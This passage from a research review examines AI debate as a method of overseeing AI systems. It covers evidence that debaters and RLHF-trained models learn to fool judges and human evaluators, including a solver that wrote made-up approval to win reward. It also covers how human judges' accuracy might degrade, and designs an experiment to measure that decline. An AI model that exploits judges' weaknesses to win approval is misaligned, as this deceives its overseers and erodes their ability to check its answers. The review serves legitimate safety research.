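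The judge's ability better predicted how bad the hacking eventually became. Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less severely (rank correlation of −0.69). Size was not a reliable predictor across model families, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely.

Twelve combinations are too few to formally distinguish between the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the large capability gap that might one day exist between people and AI systems.

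Each training step used 64 answers, so the judge fooled after 26 steps had assessed only about 1,700 answers, and the one fooled after 90 steps about 5,800. Training a debate system could take far more human judgments than that, which would be enough for debaters to learn to fool people if people were as easy to fool as these small judges. But these judges gave each answer a graded score, which contains more information than a simple verdict, and nobody knows how many human verdicts debaters would need to learn to fool people.

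### When training makes an unchanged judge more accurate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a better result from an earlier experiment, which used debates about stories that the judge could not read. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier debate experiments and then left unchanged.

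As the debaters learned to win, the judge became about four percentage points more accurate, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, though this trend was barely significant. Almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first.

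Arnesen and colleagues also tested the same arguments on a different judge, an ordinary version of GPT-4o. The debaters that did well with one judge did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the judge they trained with.

This comparison would be useful with human judges too. If debaters begin to persuade the people who reward them but not an independent group, they have probably found a weakness specific to the first group. Persuading both groups would not rule out hacking, however, because the groups might share a weakness.

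Refutation explained little of debate's advantage in this experiment. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time in double consultancy, so most of the benefit came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers.

### Models that learn to mislead people

The best-known evidence that training can exploit human judges comes from RLHF rather than debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people checked answers a language model gave before and after this training. Thirty-five people checked answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each. Ten students checked computer programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

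| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's answers, but it made the wrong ones much more convincing. Evaluators did not know which version they were checking, and in each of the three cases, at least 71% of them made more errors with the trained version. They tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Those programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

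This looks like hacking, since the evaluators' errors depended on which version of the model had produced the answer. But the model was trained on rewards from automatic substitutes for human judgment, not on these evaluators' verdicts. It learned to exploit weaknesses in those substitutes that people shared.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the text that the questions were about, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. The language model was given only the beginning of each text, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to be correct, and could raise its reward mainly by being more persuasive.

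When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. The newer model seems to have mattered as well, because when they used it with the original cuts to the text, there was no hacking, though accuracy barely improved. They repeated only one of the two reading experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

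The original human results show that people can be worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained, even when they try just as hard, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The replication also suggests that hacking depends on how easily a model can earn its reward honestly. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction. They think it did so because solving the problems was an easier way to win. Finding the right answer may be much harder when the task is an open research question.

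### From frozen judges to people

No experiment has trained debaters directly on verdicts that people gave throughout the training. But debaters can hack any judge who makes errors they can learn to cause again, and people make such errors. In the detective debates, extra rhetoric shifted human judges' verdicts even though the debaters had not been trained to persuade them. Debaters can hack a model trained to predict human verdicts in the same way as any other frozen judge.

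Human judges differ from frozen models in ways that could help. A group of people may not all share the same weaknesses, whereas Kenton and colleagues' judge was a single model with a similar design and training to the debaters it supervised. People also remember earlier debates, so someone who has read fifty critics announcing an "irrefutable flaw" may stop being impressed by the phrase, while a frozen model keeps responding to it the same way.

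Memory also makes people harder to study. A frozen judge that was given the debates from the start of training again would be as accurate as it was the first time, apart from random variation. A person who has spent months reading bluffs and exaggerated objections might judge them better or worse than before.

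## How repeated exposure could weaken or strengthen a judge

Nobody has followed human judges through months of adversarial AI debates to see how their judgment changes. The nearest evidence comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers have studied people who read the same claims many times, score long series of performances or work alongside an AI system. Some got worse at their task and others got better. None of them were judging debates, so the relevance of each result depends on how closely the task resembles a judge's work.

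### Familiar claims feel truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, after correction for the inflated results of small studies. The effect was about as strong for false statements as for true ones.

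The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. The habit is often reasonable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is also easier to follow than an incoherent one. But a debater can create the same ease by repeating a claim, and the paper's title indicates that the effect reaches even people whose existing views go against the claim.

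A judge might meet the same false claim in hundreds of debates. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested more repetitions than most researchers had. They showed 57 people trivia statements, on topics such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times each in one session. A week later, participants rated how truthful each statement was on a scale from 1 to 6.

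| Times shown | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing raised the rating by 0.62 points, the next eight by another 0.52, and the last 18 by only 0.09. If arguments behave like trivia, most of the harm from a repeated falsehood would come early in a judge's career. But Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found the effect a month after people first read the statements.

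Debate judges have some protection against the effect of repetition, because their task is to decide what is true. Ye and colleagues found that this effect was 0.47 when people simply read the statements, but fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when people judged the statements' truth on first reading. This protection seems to wear off after about two days.

Being told that a statement is false works even better. In studies that gave people some sign that the repeated statements were false, the effect reversed on average, with people rating those statements as less true than new ones. An opposing debater can also call a claim false, but debaters have a reason to say this about true claims too, so the judge cannot rely on it in the same way.

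In the model with two weights, familiarity is one of the irrelevant features that make up p. A judge could give familiarity the same weight for years and still make more mistakes, because the false claims had become more familiar. These mistakes would mostly involve claims that debaters kept repeating, and the judge might assess arguments on a new subject as well as before. Repetition is therefore more likely to leave a judge with particular false beliefs than to damage their general ability to assess arguments.

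### Judging gets easier, and scores rise

Practice also makes a task feel easier. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (O'Connor and Cheema, 2018) examined 5,511 scores that the three regular judges of the television programme *Dancing with the Stars* gave over 20 seasons. Their average scores rose season by season. Guest judges' scores did not, according to the University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time*, so it is less likely that the dancing had simply improved.

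Clearer evidence comes from an experiment in which 168 students read ten short stories in random order over two weeks, rating one a day. They tended to rate each story higher than the one before. They said that rating had become easier and quicker, but did not think they had become more generous. O'Connor and Cheema attribute the higher ratings to people mistaking the ease of judging for the quality of what they are judging. A similar rise occurred in university courses, where average grades went from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings of the same course, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*.

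Growing generosity, like general suspicion, matters mainly when people assess one answer at a time, as in consultancy or ordinary RLHF. We also cannot tell from a rise in average scores whether the students had become worse at distinguishing good stories from bad ones.

Experience can also distort a judge's standards. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found that expertise can make competition judges less accurate. They draw on adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge each new thing against what they are used to. A debate judge used to polished arguments might therefore be too hard on a plain one, though nobody has tested this.

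### Learning an AI system's mistakes

People can also pick up a bias from an AI system they work with. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, and participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI system.

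Participants then judged 300 more groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was biased towards "more sad", and could change their mind. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answer. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Participants had learned to see faces more as the system did. They were not copying its answer, because they had not seen it yet when they gave their own.

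People who saw answers from other people instead showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased. Participants' belief that they were dealing with an AI system also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told another group that the AI system's answers came from a person, "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block.

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated this by about 25 points on average made people's own estimates drift upwards by about two points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally. A judge drifting in this way might therefore not notice.

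A debate gives the judge two conflicting AI answers instead of a single one to absorb. But both debaters are often copies of the same model. If they share a mistaken assumption, neither will challenge it, and the judge will hear it from both sides in debate after debate. Such a shared bias seems the most likely kind to spread to the judge.

But these experiments used quick perceptual judgments and gave participants no reasons to examine. A judge who reads arguments slowly has more opportunity to resist. Glickman and Sharot also measured the drift in the face and dot tasks while people were still working with the algorithms, so it may not have lasted.

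### Leaving the search to the machine

Doctors who use AI might lose some of their ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and it ran on some days but not others.

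Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work could have lowered the detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually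 high rates tend to fall on their own.

The doctors also found adenomas less often with the software's help than they had before it was introduced (in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4%), although this difference could be due to chance. Changes in the patients or the workload may have made adenomas harder to find, or doctors who relied on the software may have searched less carefully even while using it.

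*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

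| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. The result does not rule out a moderate loss, because the uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference that could reconcile the two studies. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may search less carefully while AI often helps them and recover afterwards. A temporary change like this in a debate judge would not be degradation.

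The software did part of the doctor's job by pointing out where to look, and an opposing debater does part of the judge's job by pointing out flaws. Elasky and colleagues saw AI judges do much less of their own checking when a critic was present, and a human judge might also stop looking for flaws that neither debater mentions. An honest and helpful critic could encourage this habit as easily as a manipulative one.

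### Practice with the answers

Practice can also produce real skill. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the failures of expert intuition and Gary Klein its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for developing it. The situation must contain regular signs that predict the outcome, and people must practise for a long time with prompt, clear feedback on whether they read those signs correctly. Firefighters often meet both conditions. Stock pickers may have decades of practice, but the signs available to them don't predict outcomes well enough.

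Irving and Askell cited superforecasters, whose record suggests that people can sometimes stay accurate even when feedback is slow, since forecasters may wait months to learn whether they were right. But superforecasters are identified by their unusual accuracy, so their record is weak evidence about ordinary judges.

Developers could meet the second condition by telling judges the correct answer after each debate, when they know it. The first condition is harder to meet because debaters change in response to the judge. Suppose judges learn from feedback that long quotations often accompany false answers. Their verdicts improve for a while, but training then rewards debaters who defend false answers with short quotations, and the judges' rule stops working. Checking whether a quotation supports the claim would be a more lasting skill, since a debater cannot pass that check just by changing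 style.

### Practising on weakened manipulation

Psychologists have tried to teach people directly to resist manipulation. One approach, called inoculation, shows people weakened examples of misinformation so that they can resist the real thing later. The online game *Bad News*, for example, teaches six common misinformation techniques. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) tested the game on 196 people using 18 fake headlines. Those who played it became better at spotting the techniques than those who played an unrelated game.

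All 18 headlines were fake, however, so a player who had started to distrust everything would also have appeared to improve. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four repetitions of a similar experiment with more true items. Playing the game reduced people's belief in false tweets, but it reduced their belief in true tweets by the same amount or nearly so. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games mostly make people say "false" more often and do not improve their ability to tell true news from fake.

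Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) replied with a larger reanalysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. It covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. In a passage quoted in Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, they add that inoculation did not make people more suspicious in general.

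The dispute continues. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game helped people separate true Indian headlines from fake ones. Each side's analyses have favoured its earlier position. Van der Linden worked on both the 2020 experiment and the larger reanalysis, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham worked on both critical papers. The larger reanalysis is the best evidence so far that inoculation helps on average, and a failure with one game and one set of headlines does not contradict it. But inoculation may not work in a new setting such as debate.

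The benefit of training may also fade. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes a five-day game that made people better at recognising misinformation, but the gain had disappeared by the follow-up. In the paper's other experiment, the gain from a brief lesson lasted at least seven days. Judges who work for months would probably need repeated training.

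Reading many manipulative debates differs from inoculation because the game teaches players which techniques are manipulative, whereas a debate judge may be fooled by a technique and never find out. Even recognising a technique may not be enough to reach the right verdict. In the detective debates, people who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit than those who did not.

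### Blanket distrust

A judge who has read too many misleading arguments could stop responding to arguments altogether, including good ones. In the two-weight model, this blanket distrust would shrink both weights. Suppose they fall to a quarter of their original values, from 2 to 0.5 for quality and from 0.5 to 0.125 for persuasive features. The honest side has the better reasons (q = 1), and the opponent's persuasive advantage varies:

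| Persuasive features | Honest side wins, original judge | Honest side wins, distrustful judge |
|---|---|---|
| p = −1 | 82% | 59% |
| p = −3 | 62% | 53% |
| p = −5 | 38% | 47% |

Distrust hurts the honest side a lot when the opponent is only slightly more persuasive. When the opponent is extremely persuasive, distrust helps, because a judge who ignores both sides can't be exploited. But if verdicts are close to random, the debaters have little reason to be honest.

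The errors in the first row would be easier to correct than systematic ones. If eleven such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 74% of the time. Real judges' errors might not be random, though. A judge who has stopped listening to the arguments still has to choose a winner and may choose the answer they already believed, so judges with the same beliefs would make the same mistakes.

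Repetition can produce some distrust. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and this suspicion reduced their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. A judge might react the same way to a debater who repeats a point.

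The inoculation experiments show that learning about manipulation does not always have this effect. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, players of *Bad News* trusted real news slightly less in the first experiment. In the second, they trusted one set of real news items less and another set more.

These studies measured belief in individual claims, not the ability to tell which of two opposing arguments is better. A debate judge with blanket distrust would stop caring which argument is better, and none of these experiments tested for that.

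### Finding out which verdicts were wrong

Many of the people who improved could find out which answers were right. Forecasters could compare their predictions with events, and people who worked with the accurate dot algorithm saw the correct percentage after every estimate. In the research on repetition, telling people after the first reading that certain statements were false had an especially large effect. On average, they later rated those statements more than a standard deviation below new ones, although Ye and colleagues had only seven such results.

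The people whose judgment drifted usually had no such help. The students who rated short stories had no correct score to compare with their own. People who worked with the biased face system saw an answer after giving each of their own, but it was often wrong, and they learned from it anyway.

The doctors got only partial feedback. A laboratory can tell them whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but they don't find out at the time about the adenomas they missed. Debate judges could have the same problem. A mistake may come to light if someone acts on a false answer that won, but a true answer that lost may never be looked at again.

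Feedback does not explain every case. When people judged faces alone in Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, they chose "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first block and 51.9% afterwards, apparently without anyone telling them the answers. Judging a statement's truth on first reading also offers protection without feedback. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of feedback. To isolate it, researchers would have to give two groups of judges the same long series of debates and tell only one group the answers.

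If feedback is what matters, it has to be correct. A developer who did not know the correct answers could instead tell each judge how most of the others had voted, or show them a reward predictor's output. This feedback would help if the majority or the predictor was usually right. On questions where they shared a bias, the judge would learn that bias, as happened with the face system.

Developers most want to use debate on questions that have not yet been answered. On these questions, the debaters would still learn from every verdict whether their arguments had persuaded the judge, but the judge would not learn whether the verdict was correct.

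## What experiments with returning judges show, and what a decisive test would need

Nobody has yet published an experiment that measured the same people's judgment before and after long exposure to adversarial AI arguments. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from studies in which the same judges returned to assess more AI debates. Khan and colleagues used the same 21 judges for about eleven weeks and, after training, did not tell them whether their verdicts were correct. Two other research groups also had returning judges.

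### How much each judge has seen

Most people who have judged AI debates in recent experiments saw only one debate, including everyone in the detective experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* set this limit to stop one debate from affecting the verdict on the next. The limit makes sense for comparing debate with consultancy, but it prevents the experiment from showing whether judges get worse over repeated debates.

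In three other experiments, judges came back:

| Experiment | Judges | Average number judged by each person | Correct answers shown to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68, then 51 of them | 6.6 consultancies, then 8.8 debates | None described |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | 22 debates and consultancies | After every session |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 158 debates and consultancies in the first eight experiments | Only during training |

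None of the three studies reports accuracy or calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) by the number of debates a judge had already seen. They can still show how returning judges behaved and why the results are hard to interpret.

### Judges who learned the answers

Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023. They paid participants by the hour regardless of score, but ranked them on leaderboards. Many judges had also practised defending false answers as debaters. Later in the project, the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. If practice can improve judging, these judges should have improved.

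The judges came to vote strongly against any debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to punish lies severely. This usually makes sense, but it led to some wrong verdicts when the honest debater had misread the story or the dishonest debater had convinced the judge that their opponent was lying.

Judges also learned tricks for dealing with GPT-4. They could ask it to summarise the whole story, which sometimes revealed the answer it was supposed to argue against. They also became suspicious when it offered few quotations. These tricks can raise judges' accuracy without making them better at assessing arguments, and would stop working against a more skilful liar. Rising accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of better judgment.

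### Judges who did not

Khan and colleagues ran ten experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, paying their judges $35 an hour. GPT-4 models argued in the first eight, and judges' accuracy in the debates they only read stayed between 86% and 92% across those eight. The average judge had given more than 100 verdicts without feedback by the start of the eighth experiment, which was the largest.

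This is the best evidence so far against a rapid collapse. If a few dozen misleading arguments were enough to ruin someone's judgment, accuracy would probably have fallen well below 86%. But a smaller decline could have gone unnoticed, because the researchers used new questions each time and kept changing the debates. They replaced the model, told debaters to clash more, tried arguments of different lengths and selected the most persuasive of several drafts. Better arguments from the honest side could have hidden a modest decline in the judges' ability.

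The tenth experiment illustrates the opposite problem. It used the weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and weaker debaters make a poorer case for the truth. That could explain its lower accuracy, but on a graph of accuracy over time, the drop would look as if the judges had become worse at judging.

In that experiment's consultancies, judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was defending the right answer. This fits the explanation that the consultants were less persuasive, but it could also mean that judges had grown distrustful of everything they read. The change of debaters is the more likely cause, because accuracy had held up until then, but the experiment cannot rule out a change in the judges.

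### A trend that nobody has reported

The eighth experiment might allow a fairer comparison. The same model argued throughout, and each judge answered the questions in a different random order, so the questions judges saw late were no harder, on average, than those they saw early. Anyone with the order of the verdicts could compare the first half of each judge's verdicts with the second half.

With 953 verdicts, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting a fall of about seven percentage points. It would miss any decline during the first hundred or so verdicts. It also could not show whether misleading arguments had caused a decline, because no group of judges did similar work without seeing such arguments.

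Khan and colleagues required judges to explain every verdict in writing, so researchers could check whether judges gradually cited less evidence or relied more on a debater's manner. After the fourth experiment, 16 judges filled in a questionnaire, and none reported usually deciding after the first round. Asking again at the end would have shown whether they had started deciding sooner.

Michael and colleagues have released a dataset of their debates, but a trend in it would be harder to interpret because the judges' tasks changed as the judges gained experience. The researchers added consultancies only in June and AI debaters in July.

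### When the judges change but nobody's judgment does

Average accuracy can also change because the group of judges changes. Suppose 21 judges are right 85% of the time and nine are right 65% of the time, for an average of 79%. If the nine weaker judges leave, the average rises to 85% although nobody has improved. If the remaining judges then decline to 80%, the average is still one percentage point higher than at the start.

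Real judges differ enough for this to matter. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with an average of 84%. People joined and left as their availability changed, and some worked much faster than others, so the average in any month depended partly on who was working.

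Selection affected *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* more directly. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection and the judges' earlier practice could account for some of debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy.

Before reading any arguments, these judges were less than two points more accurate than the original group, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at weighing arguments. But if the earlier consultancies had made them worse at it, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit of debate. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to randomise which procedure came first and keep all the judges for both.

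### Experienced judges of competitive debating

Some competitive debating judges have far more experience than anyone in these experiments. At an invitational university tournament in 2014, researchers compared 16 highly regarded judges with 40 people who had never taken part in competitive debating. Panels of three from each group watched the same debates and ranked the four teams in each debate.

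Each judge wrote down a ranking of the teams before discussing the debate. The researchers measured disagreement within each panel on a scale from 0 to 12, on which random rankings would score about 8.9. Experienced panels averaged 5.9 and newcomers 6.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After discussion, the two kinds of panel gave the same ranking, or swapped only two adjacent teams, in 44% of cases.

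So experience had not made these judges see debates very differently from newcomers. But the comparison measured agreement, not correctness. The debates had no known answers, and the newcomers were told to rank teams by persuasiveness, so the two groups could have agreed because the same rhetoric swayed both. The experienced judges were also invited because of their past success, so they don't represent everyone who has judged many debates.

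### Comparing people who read different things

To test whether adversarial arguments damage judgment, researchers need to decide at random who reads them. One group would judge 150 AI debates over several weeks. A second would answer the same questions after reading neutral, informative texts of the same length. A third would do no reading between tests. Half of each reading group would learn the correct answer after every verdict, making five groups in total.

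Everyone would judge anchor debates, which have known answers and fixed difficulty, before the reading, just after it and several weeks later. Nobody would get feedback on these. The table gives illustrative numbers for what different explanations predict for people who got no feedback during the reading, if everyone started at 80%.

| Explanation | Adversarial debates, just after → weeks later | Neutral texts, just after → weeks later | No reading, just after → weeks later |
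|---|---|---|---|
| Judge degradation | 70% → 70% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% |
| Fatigue from any long judging task | 70% → 80% | 70% → 80% | 80% → 80% |
| Practice at judging in general | 85% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 80% → 80% |
| Practice at resisting misleading arguments | 85% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% |

The neutral group separates the effect of misleading arguments from that of repetitive work, and the final test separates lasting damage from tiredness.

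The researchers should prepare all the debates in advance, so that nobody can mistake judge hacking for degradation. In real training, the debaters would adapt to the judges, which might do more harm.

Anchor debates are harder to arrange because judges may remember the answers. For this reason, Khan and colleagues never reused a story with their human judges, which left them with 200 suitable questions. The solution is to prepare three sets of ten anchor debates and vary the order in which judges get them, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets affects every test equally. With 150 other debates between the tests, each judge would need 180 questions, just under the 200 available.

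The anchor debates should cover subjects absent from the reading, so that false beliefs judges picked up from it do not affect the results. If accuracy fell only on anchors where the false side is more persuasive, that would suggest that judges had begun to give more weight to style. If it fell on all anchors, that would suggest that they had become less attentive or had stopped listening to either side. Adding a few consultancies would show whether judges had become more suspicious.

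The researchers also need to test people who stop judging partway through, and count them in the group they were assigned to. If the judges whom the debates affected most quit and were left out of the results, the remaining judges would look unharmed.

### How many judges it would take

Suppose that people who read neutral texts are right in 80% of the anchor debates and that adversarial debates reduce this to 70%. The standard formula for the number of verdicts needed in each group is:

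n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.7. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 verdicts per group.

This would be enough if every verdict came from a different person. Ten verdicts from one judge contain less information than ten from different judges, because some people are consistently better than others. If m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge, the researchers must multiply the total by:

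1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each judge gives ten verdicts and the correlation between the same judge's verdicts is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 551 verdicts, or 56 judges, in each group.

A correlation of 0.1 is a reasonable guess. Michael and colleagues estimated how much their judges differed in skill, and their figures imply a correlation of about 0.03 for debates between people and 0.12 for debates between AI systems. Both estimates are rough because they come from only 19 judges.

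Asking each judge for more verdicts only partly makes up for having few judges. If each judge assessed 50 anchor debates, the experiment would still need 35 judges per group, and at this correlation no number of debates would reduce that number below 29. The experiments with 19 and 21 judges were therefore too small for this comparison, even if all their judges had been in a single group.

If differences in skill between judges are stable, adjusting for each judge's score on the first set of anchor debates lowers the requirement from 56 judges per group to about 40. Recruiting 56 would still be safer, because some judges will drop out.

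Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Without that adjustment, a study would need about 210 judges per group to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. This is a serious limitation if judges are only just good enough for debate to work.

Testing whether feedback protects judges also takes more people. Feedback might make everyone better at the task, so the researchers would have to show that it helped the adversarial group more than the group that read neutral texts. If feedback prevented the whole ten-point fall and had no other effect, they would need about 103 judges in each of the four reading groups.

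Even the smaller version would cost about $270,000 in wages at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes per session, so 180 sessions would take each person 33 hours. The group with no reading would do only the anchor debates, so the five groups of 56 would work about 7,700 hours in total.

A finding of no decline would apply only to about 150 debates with arguments of that kind, far fewer than the thousand or so tasks per person that Irving and Askell could not rule out. To study exposure on that scale, researchers could ask some of the judges to continue and test them with new anchor debates after every 150 debates. They would need several times as many questions as the 200 available for the story debates.

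## What judge degradation would mean for debate-based oversight

That experiment would tell developers whether judges decline. How much a decline would matter depends on what debate needs from its judges. The argument that degradation would undermine oversight has four premises:

1. Verdicts supply the reward that trains the debaters.
2. Random errors in those verdicts average out over training.
3. Systematic errors do not average out if debaters can find arguments that cause them.
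4. A judge who declines makes more of these systematic errors as training continues, and nobody has the true answers that would reveal them.

### From a worse judge to a worse system

Human verdicts shape the reward even when a model trained to predict them does most of the judging, but a decline in human judgment would then affect the debaters only when developers retrained that model. Buhl and colleagues assume a simulated judge of this kind in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their safety case therefore requires people's systematic error to stay within some limit and the simulated judge to stay close to the people it imitates.

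If judges degraded only by making more random errors, debate training would become slower and more expensive, but honesty would remain the better strategy. Suppose a judge picks the wrong side at random in 10% of debates, so the honest side wins 90%. If the error rate rises to 30%, the honest side still wins most debates, but it takes about nine times as many verdicts to show this with the same certainty. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training".

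In practice, judges' errors often go mostly in one direction. In 14 of the 20 experimental conditions that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the AI judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. Training against a judge with this bias does not necessarily teach a debater to lie, because the judge may still accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The danger comes when the errors are concentrated on something a debater can produce at will, such as the made-up approval that Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to write.

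A decline in judgement could lead training to push both debaters towards style well before the honest side stopped winning most debates. In the model with two weights, the original judge gave quality a weight of 2 and persuasive features a weight of 0.5. Suppose a debater can improve its style three times as easily as its reasons. With the original judge, a given amount of effort gains 2 if spent on reasons and 1.5 if spent on style. After the weights drift to 1.5 and 1.0, the same effort gains 1.5 on reasons and 3 on style.

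The premise that judges decline has the least evidence. In related tasks, some people drifted and others improved, and no published experiment has settled which happens to debate judges. The decline would also have to make judges' errors systematic, as it would if they came to trust fluency. Judges who stopped listening to either side might add mostly random errors. It is much safer to assume that nobody would notice the decline from the reward alone, because in Kenton and colleagues' experiment the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts got worse.

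### How much human error the theory allows

Formal theories of debate treat the human judge as an "oracle" that takes in a question and returns an answer. Hilton and Irving (2025), in a post for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), consider how debate could work when the oracle makes systematic errors. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

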